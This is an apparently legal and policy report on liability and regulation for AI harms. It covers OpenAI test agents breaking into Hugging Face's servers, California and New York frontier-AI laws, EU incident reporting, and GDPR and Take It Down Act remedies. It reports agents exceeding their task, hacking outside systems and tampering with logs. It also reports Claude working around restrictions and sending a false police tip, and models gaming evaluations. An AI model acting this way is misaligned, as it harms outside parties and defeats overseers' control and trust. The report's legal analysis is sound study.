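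Neither suit would clearly compensate Hugging Face. Hugging Face lost time and money because of the agents, but OpenAI did not receive that money, so it may have nothing to return. Neither case appears to have produced a ruling by early December 2026. Florida, which had sued OpenAI in June, asked a court on 28 September to temporarily stop the company from developing its technology further.

### Were the agents "rogue"?

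Companies, journalists and even LASST have called the agents "rogue". In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue that this word helps OpenAI by making an ordinary management failure look like a machine's rebellion. They think investigators should start with what people decided. They count 64 days between the first warning in May and the final shutdown, during which OpenAI staff saw unauthorised internet use, let a test continue after an alert, found an internal system compromised and restarted the tests two days later.

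Several earlier decisions also made the break-in more likely. OpenAI trained the prototype to be persistent and to collaborate, gave it tasks with no known solution, and did not run its existing monitoring on the test. It has since found that its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when tested with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT. A company that chooses these conditions strongly influences what its agents do, even if it does not choose their targets.

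The agents were rogue in the sense that they departed from their task. One agent's written reasoning noted that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", and some agents refused to join in. But calling them rogue does not settle who is at fault. An owner who leaves the gate open may be to blame when their dog bites a visitor, even though the dog was not following instructions. LASST uses the word "rogue" against OpenAI, because knowing that agents had gone rogue and failing to stop them would be worse than not knowing.

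OpenAI can still reasonably argue that its surprise should count in its favour. Negligence law judges people by what they could have expected at the time, and disasters tend to look predictable afterwards. OpenAI had isolated the agents and tested the isolation, and there was no public example of separate agents organising an attack like this one. A court that ignored this would treat a developer that had taken every sensible precaution the same as one that had taken none. It would impose strict liability while calling it negligence, and developers would lose one of their reasons to be careful.

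This argument is strong for the first messages between agents in May, but it had become much weaker by 7 July, when OpenAI restarted the tests after finding that an intruder had taken over one of its systems. Negligence law does not require a defendant to foresee the exact victim or method. It was enough that agents instructed to hack, and already known to have reached the internet, could foreseeably attack somebody outside the company.

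OpenAI could reply that no single person had put the warnings together. It says the leaders who responded on 5 July did not understand the significance of the agents' communication, although another team had noticed it in May. That explains the decision to restart, but a company that tests dangerous models needs a way to pass such warnings on. OpenAI concluded that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", which comes close to admitting carelessness, although its technical report uses the milder "could have".

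Learned Hand's formula also supports the critics. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI improved that system with hindsight, so the version it had in July might have done worse. But monitoring mainly requires computing power and staff time. It would also have let OpenAI measure the models' hacking abilities and intervene when an agent went outside its task, whereas safeguards that made the models refuse to hack would have spoiled the test.

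### What California's AB 316 changes

California has ruled out the simplest form of the rogue-agent defence. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used AI may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Air Canada's apparent claim that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions would fail under this law.

AB 316 prevents OpenAI from arguing that it is not responsible because the agents did it, but losing that defence does not by itself make a defendant liable. A defendant can still present evidence about causation, whether it could have foreseen the harm, and other people's fault. OpenAI may therefore argue that no reasonable developer would have expected the agents to behave as they did, and a court would then have to consider the warnings described above.

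The law refers to harm to the plaintiff, so it would clearly apply if Hugging Face sued. It should also apply to LASST if the court accepts that the group suffered a loss. It is less certain to apply to the attorney general, because he enforces laws on the public's behalf. He may not need it, since his complaint is mainly about OpenAI's own testing and statements.

### Which legal theory fits best?

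Suppose Hugging Face changed its mind and sued for the cost of investigating the intrusion and rebuilding its servers. It could try four theories:

| Theory | What it would have to establish | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | OpenAI failed to take reasonable care and this caused the loss | Courts seldom award damages for purely financial loss |
| Vicarious liability | OpenAI answers for a wrong that someone else committed | An AI agent is not a legal person |
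| Strict liability for dangerous activities | The testing was abnormally dangerous and caused the loss | The rule traditionally covers injury and damage to property |
| Computer crime law | OpenAI knowingly or intentionally gained access without permission | OpenAI's staff may not have known about the access |

Negligence fits the facts best because the strongest evidence concerns people's decisions. But California courts generally do not let one business recover purely financial losses from another through a negligence claim unless the two had a special relationship. Hugging Face could argue that the agents damaged its property when they altered its servers, or that OpenAI's position as its customer created such a relationship, though neither argument is certain to succeed.

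If the OpenAI staff who let the test continue on 27 June were careless, OpenAI is vicariously liable as their employer. Vicarious liability is harder to apply to the software, because the ordinary rule requires a wrongdoer who can commit a legal wrong. LASST's statement that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" sounds like established law partly because "agent" is also a legal term, as in the Workday case.

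A court willing to extend the rule could usefully draw on employment law. An employer is generally liable for harm caused by a delivery driver who speeds against orders to finish a round, but not by one who abandons the round to visit a friend. The agents at Hugging Face were more like the speeding driver, because they were still trying to complete OpenAI's test. Under this approach, OpenAI could not excuse itself by showing that the agents had exceeded their instructions. The approach would also apply to developers who had been careful, which makes it close to strict liability.

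Porcaro's proposal to treat such tests as ultrahazardous would reach the same result more directly. Few companies test models with these abilities, so OpenAI could hardly call the activity common. But courts apply this rule to activities that remain highly dangerous even when everyone takes reasonable care. If Hugging Face proved that ordinary monitoring would have stopped the agents, it would strengthen its negligence claim but weaken its argument that the tests were highly dangerous even with reasonable care. It could plead both, though a judge might well decide that negligence was sufficient.

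Computer crime law offers the most suitable damages, since California's statute and the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act both let victims sue for some of the costs of dealing with an intrusion. But California's law requires knowing access, and the federal law requires intentional access. LASST alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access with actual knowledge or "in willful blindness", which generally means strongly suspecting the truth and deliberately avoiding confirmation.

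The agents' written reasoning mentions acting without permission, but this does not prove what OpenAI knew, because a company's knowledge normally comes from the people who work for it. The June alert shows that staff knew about misbehaviour inside OpenAI's own network. To prove wilful blindness, a claimant would need evidence that someone suspected the agents were attacking outsiders and chose not to look. AB 316 would stop OpenAI from blaming the agents, but it would not help prove what employees knew.

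### Anthropic's incidents

Other developers have had similar problems with less serious consequences. On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes how its Claude models acted on real websites during tests and everyday work inside the company. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. In most cases Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic judged the effects minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

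In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police system marked the tip as spam. According to Fortune, the police still called it "unacceptable" that two months passed before Anthropic detected and reported the tip. A person who invents evidence about a murder can face prosecution, but such offences usually require knowing that the information is false. Nobody at Anthropic knew the model had sent the tip.

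A civil claim would also achieve little, because the tip caused hardly any loss. If detectives had questioned an innocent man because of it, he might have had a negligence claim against Anthropic. The police learned about the tip only because the company told them. For small harms like this one, a duty to look for incidents and report them promptly would be more useful than a right to damages. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself has warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question.

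### Regulators and new proposals

A US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and the attorneys general of several states have opened inquiries into the Hugging Face incident. In August, the European Commission asked OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers about their safety practices. The EU's AI Act mainly regulates models that companies put on the European market, so GPT-5.6 Sol's role in the attack might matter more in the EU than that of the unreleased prototype, even though the prototype played a larger part.

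On 1 October Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* (Lopez, 2026) describes it as a bill to hold the companies behind AI agents liable when the agents hack into other people's systems. Its effect would depend on what a victim had to prove. If victims did not have to prove intent or carelessness, Hugging Face could recover its costs without showing what OpenAI's staff knew. If they had to prove knowledge, the bill would add little to existing computer crime law.

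The bill would also need to define which company is "behind" an agent. In July that was simple, since OpenAI had developed the models and was running the test. If a bank hired a software firm to build an agent on OpenAI's model, and the agent hacked a competitor, all three companies might deny that the agent was theirs. The liability framework that Altman has suggested for such models might make developers answer for the most dangerous abilities, but it could also limit what they owe.

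### Agents that nobody can trace

All these theories assume that the victim can identify a company to sue. Hugging Face had thousands of records of the attack but did not know which model was responsible. It found out because OpenAI discovered Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted it, and the two companies then compared their findings. A less honest developer, or a criminal, might have stayed silent.

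The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, launched a project on 10 November to make agents easier to trace. Its Agent Name Service is meant to work somewhat like the domain names and security certificates that let people check who runs a website. A bank could then refuse to deal with an agent without a verified owner. This would help with agents that do ordinary business under their own names, but it would probably not have identified OpenAI's agents, which were using other people's login details.

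Lopez, founder of the AI Rights Institute, worries about agents that no longer have an owner. An agent might copy itself to a rented server and pay the bills from its own cryptocurrency wallet. Lopez accepts that nobody has documented such a case. If one occurred, whoever released the agent could still be held negligent if they could be found. The firm renting out the server might be easier to find, and a law could require it to know its customers and shut down agents that were causing harm. But it would be a poor source of compensation, because it would usually have had no part in designing the agent and no reason to suspect it before the first complaint.

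## What must companies do before harm occurs?

OpenAI restarted the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in because the leaders in charge did not understand a warning that another team had noticed in May. A company can make this kind of failure less likely by deciding in advance who looks for danger, who can delay a release and who checks their work. Some laws and voluntary standards now call for developers to do this and to keep records that outsiders can examine.

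### Naming the people responsible

The AI Act's duties fall on companies. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can choose to sign, assigns some of the work to particular people inside them. Commitment 8 of the Code applies to models with systemic risk and sets out four responsibilities, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu:

| Responsibility | Who holds it | Task |
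|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee or an independent council | Supervises how the company manages risk |
| Ownership | Executives whose work creates the risk, such as the head of research or product | Manage the risk from the models |
| Support and monitoring | An executive who does not run research or product, such as a chief risk officer | Assesses risks and monitors how the company manages them |
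| Assurance | Someone such as the head of internal audit | Tells the board whether the assessments and safeguards are adequate |

Suppose the laboratory in the pharmacy case is about to release a new model. Its safety framework says that safeguards must block 99% of requests for help with hacking, but tests two weeks before the release show that they block only 96%. The head of product is responsible for this risk, so he has to improve the safeguards, delay the release or limit who can use the model. The chief risk officer, whose team ran the tests, advises a delay. She has no sales target to meet, because the Code does not let her also run product or research. The head of internal audit checks whether the tests resembled real attacks and reports to the board's risk committee, so the committee will hear from someone else if the head of product wants to release the model at 96%.

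This part of the Code does not give the risk officer a veto, so the company must decide who makes the final decision. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (28 October 2026) finds that the four responsibilities need more clarification than the rest of Commitment 8. It offers developers a checklist and compares the Code with good practice in other safety-critical industries. Companies must describe in their safety frameworks who holds each responsibility, which makes it harder to claim later that someone else was responsible.

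Naming people achieves little if they lack the means to act, so Commitment 8 also requires companies to give them enough staff, money, computing power and access to information. At OpenAI, access to information might have mattered most. Without it, a risk officer could become a moral crumple zone, blamed for a release she had no way of judging.

BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that the developer must also send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards before releasing the model on the market. The developer must keep descriptions of its tests and safeguards for at least ten years after the release. In the example, the AI Office could ask why the laboratory had released a model that missed its own target.

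Following the Code does not prove that a company has complied with the AI Act, so the AI Office must still assess compliance itself. The Commission can demand information, inspect models, order recalls and impose fines, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The company pays any fine and decides whether its head of product also faces consequences.

### Voluntary standards

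Other frameworks cover more companies but are less binding. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 and added a profile for generative AI in 2024. ISO 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Singapore published a framework for generative AI in 2024 and another for AI agents in January 2026.

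| Framework | Who acts | Record | Who checks | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Any organisation that adopts it, with senior leaders responsible for decisions about risk | Whatever the organisation documents | Nobody has to | No penalty |
| ISO 42001 | Top management, which assigns roles | Policies, risk and impact assessments, audit results | Internal auditors, and an outside body if the organisation wants a certificate | The organisation must correct the problem or may lose its certificate |
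| Singapore, generative AI | Developers and deployers, according to their control | Disclosures about data, testing and safeguards | Outside testers, if the company uses them | No penalty |
| Singapore, AI agents | The organisation using the agent, which chooses people to approve important actions | Test results and logs of the agent's actions | Mostly the organisation itself | No penalty, though ordinary law still applies |

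NIST's profile lists 12 risks, including "confabulation", its term for confident false answers. A pharmacy chain that followed the profile would test its AI assistant for wrong doses, decide what error rate it could accept and record who accepted it. An ISO 42001 certificate would add an outside auditor's opinion that the chain has a working system for managing AI, but would not show that the assistant's doses are right. The auditor could find every assessment complete and signed even if the chain had never tested a question about an elderly patient.

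Under Singapore's framework for agents, the companies in the supply chain would decide beforehand what an agent may access and which actions need a person's approval. An agent that reorders stock might be allowed to buy bandages on its own but need approval to buy opioids. Setting such limits takes less work than monitoring everything the agent does, and they still work when the agent behaves unexpectedly, provided that it can't get around them.

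### California's SB 53

California has made part of this voluntary system binding. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047, and the new law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It covers "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. The heaviest duties apply only to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

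The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company recognises dangerous abilities, decides on releases, uses outside assessors and controls the models its own staff use. When the developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. Normally, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. That duty covers models like OpenAI's unreleased prototype, if they are large enough.

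The law lets each company choose its own safety standard, rather than setting a level of safety that every model must reach, and the state can penalise a company that falls short of the standard it chose. A company's framework might follow NIST's guidance or ISO 42001, which Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* gives as examples. A company that promised to follow one of these and failed to do so could owe up to $1 million, even though the standard itself is voluntary.

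This arrangement rewards vague promises, because a promise to take hacking seriously is much harder to break than a promise to test every model for hacking ability before release. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good reason to keep particular tests out of a statute, but a weaker reason to let companies make promises too vague for anyone to tell whether they kept them.

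SB 53 also protects some employees who report catastrophic dangers or breaches of the law. A developer may not punish them or use a contract to silence them, and a large developer must give them an anonymous way to report concerns inside the company. If a dismissed employee shows that a report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed that person anyway.

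These protections cover only employees whose work concerns the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. A sales engineer who came across a suppressed test result would probably not qualify. The title's "illusion" is too strong, though, because SB 53 leaves in place California's general law protecting employees who report violations.

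Only the attorney general can seek the law's penalties, and only from large developers. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of revenue for a company that barely qualifies as large, and a much smaller share for the leading laboratories.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes the same approach. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but thought it imposed broad duties without enough detail, and in March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it closer to SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois has since enacted a similar law, SB 315.

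| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | None in the Act | Yes |
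| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |

The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* requires frameworks to describe "in detail" how a company handles each subject, a phrase missing from California's law. It also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, funded by the large developers, to administer the Act, so the state can ask questions before an accident occurs. Those developers must file a statement of who owns them before operating a frontier model in New York.

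None of these laws gives an injured person a new claim for compensation. Congress could also pass a law that overrides them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that a December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

### Which incidents companies must report

Incident reports let a regulator notice a pattern that no single company can see. NTIA also thought that reports and audits could help to establish who was responsible for what. Much depends on what counts as an incident. SB 53 covers four kinds:

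- someone tampers with or steals a frontier model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

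The state said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet this threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Nobody was hurt, so only the fourth kind could have applied. The agents' attempts to tamper with logs might have qualified, since the test was meant to reveal hacking skill rather than deception, but the deception would also have had to increase the risk of catastrophe. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Pho that Newsom should have signed the original one.

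New York's law uses the same four categories, so it would not have covered the break-in either, despite its shorter deadline. This is a serious weakness, because a regulator can learn as much from a near miss as from a disaster, with much less harm done.

The EU's Code of Practice covers many more incidents. Its deadlines for a first report depend on the harm and run from the day the developer learns that its model was involved:

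| Harm | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

If this rule had applied to the break-in, OpenAI's five days would have started on 20 July, when it identified its agents' connection to the intrusion. The father's overdose could count as serious harm to health under the Code, but California's law would not require a report about a single wrong dose.

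The laboratory can report the overdose only if it learns of it. The Code therefore asks developers to tell deployers and users how to report incidents, and to search news stories, police reports and social media for cases. The first report covers what happened, who was hurt and what the developer has done about it. A final report, due within 60 days of resolving the incident, must analyse the cause, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed. That analysis could show the father whether the error began with the chain's instructions or the model.

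Under the Code, companies send these reports to regulators, and California exempts reports filed under its law from public records requests, so the public may never see them. From January 2027, California will publish a yearly summary without company names. Confidentiality may encourage companies to be frank, and it keeps security weaknesses from attackers. But it also prevents journalists and researchers from checking whether a company told the state the truth, so the state needs experts to do that.

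### Who checks the companies

Legislators have repeatedly considered requiring outside checks on AI companies and then decided against it. CSIS recounts that California's legislature added a third-party evaluator requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. New York removed a similar requirement after fierce opposition. Both states now ask companies only how far outside evaluators were involved, and companies may lawfully answer that none were.

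Illinois kept the requirement for an independent audit. From 2028, large developers there must pay for one every year, and the auditor must meet rules on competence and conflicts of interest, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, so a company whose framework promises two days of testing can pass if it does two days, even if two weeks were needed.

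Testing the model itself has become harder. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often recognise when they are in a test and exploit loopholes in it, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit group, told NTIA that audits before release may also miss how a system behaves once people use it in a particular setting. For example, a model could pass in the laboratory and still misread the chain's leaflets.

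The federal government tests some models before release, but only if their developers agree. CSIS lists Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI as having agreements with the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. An executive order in June 2026 kept pre-release access voluntary. A company can therefore refuse testing when it has the most to hide, although refusing might attract attention.

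*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, defends the law as a first step that lets the state gather evidence before writing stricter rules. It concludes that California still has to strengthen outside evaluation and make sure it learns enough about serious incidents. The break-in that fell below the threshold supports the second conclusion.

### Do companies keep their promises?

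Companies have made more safety promises than before. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. There is less evidence about whether companies follow these frameworks, and most of it concerns what they disclose.

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which recorded a fall in openness, gave developers an average of 41 points out of 100 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. Because IBM faces many of the same commercial pressures, the gap suggests that secrecy is largely a choice. The index measures only openness, so a company could score well and still release a dangerous model.

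*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on eight promises they had made to the US government. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%. The average for protecting model weights from theft was only 17%. The scores are based on public information, so some companies may have done more than they disclosed, but outsiders deciding whether to trust a company have the same information.

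These scores mostly predate SB 53, so they cannot show whether legal penalties help. An early dispute shows how hard the law may be to apply. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards its framework promised for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. A company that writes its own rules can later rely on ambiguities in them. One remedy would be to interpret unclear promises against the company, as courts often do with unclear contracts.

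### Loosening oversight in stages

A pilot in Utah reduces human checking of an AI system as people gain experience with it. On 5 October 2026, the state began letting an AI from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

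The rarer an error is, the less likely the early stages are to reveal it. If the AI made a harmful mistake with 1% of patients, there would be a 37% chance that it made none with the first 100 (0.99<sup>100</sup>). The chance of none with 500 would be under 1%, so the later reviews would almost certainly find the problem. But if the rate were 0.1%, there would be a 61% chance of seeing no mistakes in all 500.

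The weekly sample finds common faults much more reliably than rare ones. Suppose the AI writes 400 prescriptions a week and a physician checks 20. A single wrong prescription has a 5% chance of being in the sample. If an update made 20 of the 400 prescriptions wrong, the physician would have about a 65% chance of seeing at least one in the first week.

Nolla's AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, so most mistakes should be mild. That makes a trial of 500 patients more reasonable than it would be for painkillers. The pharmacy chain could use the same method, with a pharmacist approving the assistant's first answers about doses, but it should require a much longer record before checking only samples. It should also restart the process whenever the laboratory changes the model.

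### Precaution when nobody can explain the system

Staged oversight assumes that experience with one use will show whether a system is safe. Nakao questions whether examining uses one at a time is enough. He sees two options if nobody can make generative AI explainable. Society could prohibit it, at least for public or high-risk decisions, because nobody can answer for the results. Or society could keep using it, as people use natural processes they do not fully understand. He calls generative AI in this second case "artificially created nature".

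Nakao would then apply the precautionary principle, under which people guard against a possible harm before science has established its cause. In one of his examples, a chemical plant may operate until people nearby show signs of harm, and then it must stop at once, even without proof that it is to blame. In the other, a new medicine may not go on sale until trials have shown that it is safe. Society has not agreed which rule should apply to generative AI. Today's chatbots are mostly treated like the chemical plant, though few rules would make a company switch one off at the first signs of harm.

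Nakao wants members of the public to help decide, through citizens' juries, consensus conferences and online forums, because experts have dominated the discussion so far. A citizens' jury can judge questions about values, such as whether quicker access to medical advice is worth a certain number of wrong doses, but not whether a test of a model was sound. Its verdict would matter only if a government or company had to respond to it, and Nakao does not say who would have to.

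The alternative is to regulate each use according to its risk. Nakao accepts that this is rational, and the arguments for it are strong. The same model can write a birthday poem or suggest a dose of warfarin, and a rule strict enough for the dose would be far too strict for the poem. A deployer can also test one use far more thoroughly than anyone can test a general-purpose model. Regulators who wait for proof also cause harm if patients who cannot get a doctor's appointment go untreated in the meantime.

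Nakao replies that a ruling on one use covers only one aspect of the technology. Countries regulate particular uses of nuclear energy, such as weapons, but also have basic agreements on how to manage it and its waste. The Hugging Face break-in supports his point. It happened during a test, before anyone had put the prototype to use, so rules about hiring or medical advice would not have prevented it.

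Precaution therefore seems most justified for abilities that are dangerous in any setting, such as hacking, and regulation by use for harms that depend on the setting, such as a wrong dose. The EU already does some of both. Precaution also requires someone to decide what evidence would stop a release and who has the power to stop it. The laboratory in the example had still not settled these questions when its safeguards reached only 96%.

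## How can a person who has been harmed enforce their rights?

When precautions fail, the people harmed need someone who will hear their complaint and can order a remedy. Under the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, states must protect people from abuses by companies, companies should respect human rights, and victims should have access to an effective remedy. A remedy can be money, an apology, a correction, or a change that stops the harm from happening again.

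The Guiding Principles are not a treaty, so nobody can sue a chatbot company for breaking them. The part about governments mostly repeats duties they already have under human rights treaties. The part about companies sets out society's expectation that they look for harm their products may do to people's rights, prevent it, and help put right any harm they caused or contributed to. These expectations become binding only when a legislature writes them into law, as France did in 2017 for its largest companies. The principles also call for companies to run their own accessible and fair complaint procedures. A developer that answered every complaint with an automated reply would fall short of this, but the principles carry no penalty.

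### A treaty on AI and human rights

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, has drafted a treaty called the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. States that join it would have to provide effective remedies when AI systems violate human rights. They would also have to make sure people receive enough information about a system to contest decisions that relied on it.

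The convention does not appear to have been in force by early December 2026. According to the Council of Europe, it needs five ratifications, at least three of them by the organisation's member states, and takes effect on the first day of the month after a further three months have passed. The European Union ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), which counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member state. Albania's signature in June brought the number of signatories to 21 (Council of Europe, 2026), but a signature alone does not bind a country to the treaty's terms. Even if a fifth ratification came on 5 December, the convention would not take effect until 1 April 2027.

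The convention's effect on companies will also vary, because each country can either apply the rules to them directly or deal with them through other suitable measures. Ukraine has chosen the second option, according to its declaration in the Dutch Treaty Database. In either case the convention binds the state, so a victim would still need a national law to use against the company.

### Rights that people can use in Europe

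In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to generative AI whenever it processes information about an identifiable person. People can ask a company what data it holds about them and demand that it correct or erase false data. The company normally has one month to respond, and can take two more months if the request is complex.

A generative model is harder to correct than a database. In 2024 a Norwegian man, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, asked ChatGPT who he was. It combined true details about his home town and children with an invented story that he had murdered two of his sons. The privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority on his behalf in March 2025. OpenAI had no "convictions" record to edit. A developer can block answers about a particular name, but noyb argues that hiding a false statement does not correct it. A reliable block might still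 be enough for Holmen if it also worked in products that other businesses had built on the same model.

The GDPR also gives people a right to an explanation when a computer alone makes a decision with legal or similarly serious effects. In Austria, a phone company refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that she was entitled to know which procedure and principles had actually produced her result. A company that invokes trade secrets must show them to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. This ruling could help someone whom an AI system rejects for a loan, but not the father in the pharmacy case, because an answer about painkillers is not a decision about him.

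The AI Act adds further rights, but several of them depend on the high-risk rules that the EU has delayed:

| Right or duty | What it offers | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Access, correction and erasure (GDPR) | Lets people challenge false personal data | Applies |
| Explanation of fully automated decisions (GDPR) | Shows how a system reached a result | Applies |
| Complaint to a data protection authority | The authority must investigate and report back, and the person can go to court if it does not | Applies |
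| Complaint under the AI Act | Anyone can report a suspected breach, but the authority does not have to rule on their case | Applies |
| Collective action | An approved organisation can sue on behalf of many consumers | Applies to duties already in force |
| Notice that a high-risk system is helping to decide about someone | Tells people there is something to question | Starts 2 December 2027 |
| Explanation of decisions that rely on a high-risk system | Covers decisions that a human made with AI's help | Probably unusable until 2 December 2027 |
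| Fundamental rights impact assessment | Makes some deployers consider harm in advance | Starts 2 December 2027 |

The entry on explanations reads "probably" because a company could say that the AI Act's right to an explanation does not yet apply to any of its systems. The right was due to start in August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk for tasks like hiring do not start until December 2027.

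Collective actions make small claims worth bringing. If a company cheats 50,000 chatbot subscribers out of €20 each, none of them would hire a lawyer, but a consumer organisation could sue for the whole €1 million. Some countries include every affected consumer unless they object, and others require each consumer to sign up. These actions protect consumers, so a rejected job applicant may not be able to join one.

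The impact assessments will cover public bodies, private firms that provide public services, companies that assess creditworthiness, and insurers that use AI to price life and health cover. For example, a council that wants to use a generative model to rank applications for housing benefit will first have to describe whom the model could harm and how, who will oversee it, and how people can complain. The council must send the results to the supervising authority, but a rejected applicant has no general right to read the whole assessment. The GDPR already requires a similar assessment when the use of personal data is likely to put people at high risk, so the council would have to do some of this work today.

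### The Take It Down Act

In the United States, a person whose intimate image is published without their consent can demand its removal without a lawyer. Under the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), a platform that receives a valid request must remove the image as soon as possible, and within 48 hours. It must also make reasonable efforts to remove any identical copies it knows about. The duty covers public websites and apps that mainly host what users post, and sites that regularly publish such images, but not email.

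Platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up a way to receive removal requests. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, enforces the duty. On the day of the deadline, the FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints about platforms that fail to act. It had already written to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, to remind them of the deadline. Soon afterwards, the FTC (2026) warned 12 "nudify" sites, which turn pictures of clothed people into nudes, that they appeared to be breaking the law by giving victims no way to request removal. Each violation can cost up to $53,088. As of early December, the agency did not appear to have sued or fined anyone under the Act.

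Prosecutors have done more with the Act's criminal provisions. Publishing a realistic sexual fake of an adult without consent can bring up to two years in prison if it harms the person or the publisher meant it to, and up to three years if the image shows a minor. James Strahler of Ohio, the first person convicted under the Act, had used dozens of AI platforms and more than 100 models on his phone to make over 700 images, according to Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026). He received 15 years, as 404 Media's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* reports, but he had also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of child sexual abuse, so his sentence is a poor guide to what someone would receive for publishing a single fake. In May, prosecutors in Brooklyn charged two more men, one of whom had allegedly published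 at least 240 albums of fake pornography of politicians, musicians and singers, according to Fortune's *They created AI nudes that got millions of views online* (2026).

The Act doesn't cover some images that people would find humiliating. It takes its definition of an intimate image from an earlier law that requires nudity or sexual conduct. Masnick, on the blog Techdirt, criticises the use of Grok to put strangers in bathing suits, but such images probably don't qualify. The criminal offence also requires publication, so it doesn't cover a person who makes a fake and keeps it private.

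### Does the Act invite wrongful removals?

A platform risks a large penalty if it ignores a valid request but usually risks nothing if it mistakenly removes a lawful picture, because the Act protects removals made in good faith, as the law firm Latham & Watkins points out. The digital rights group EFF therefore expects small sites to remove whatever anyone reports, including satire and journalism, since they cannot investigate a claim in 48 hours. Larger sites may rely on automated filters that flag legal material. EFF also fears that services that can't read their users' encrypted messages might abandon encryption to comply.

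The Act requires the person reporting an image to sign a statement that they believe in good faith that it is not consensual, but it sets no penalty for a false statement. EFF notes that President Trump has said he would use the Act because he is "treated badly". A politician could, for instance, report an unflattering cartoon as an intimate image.

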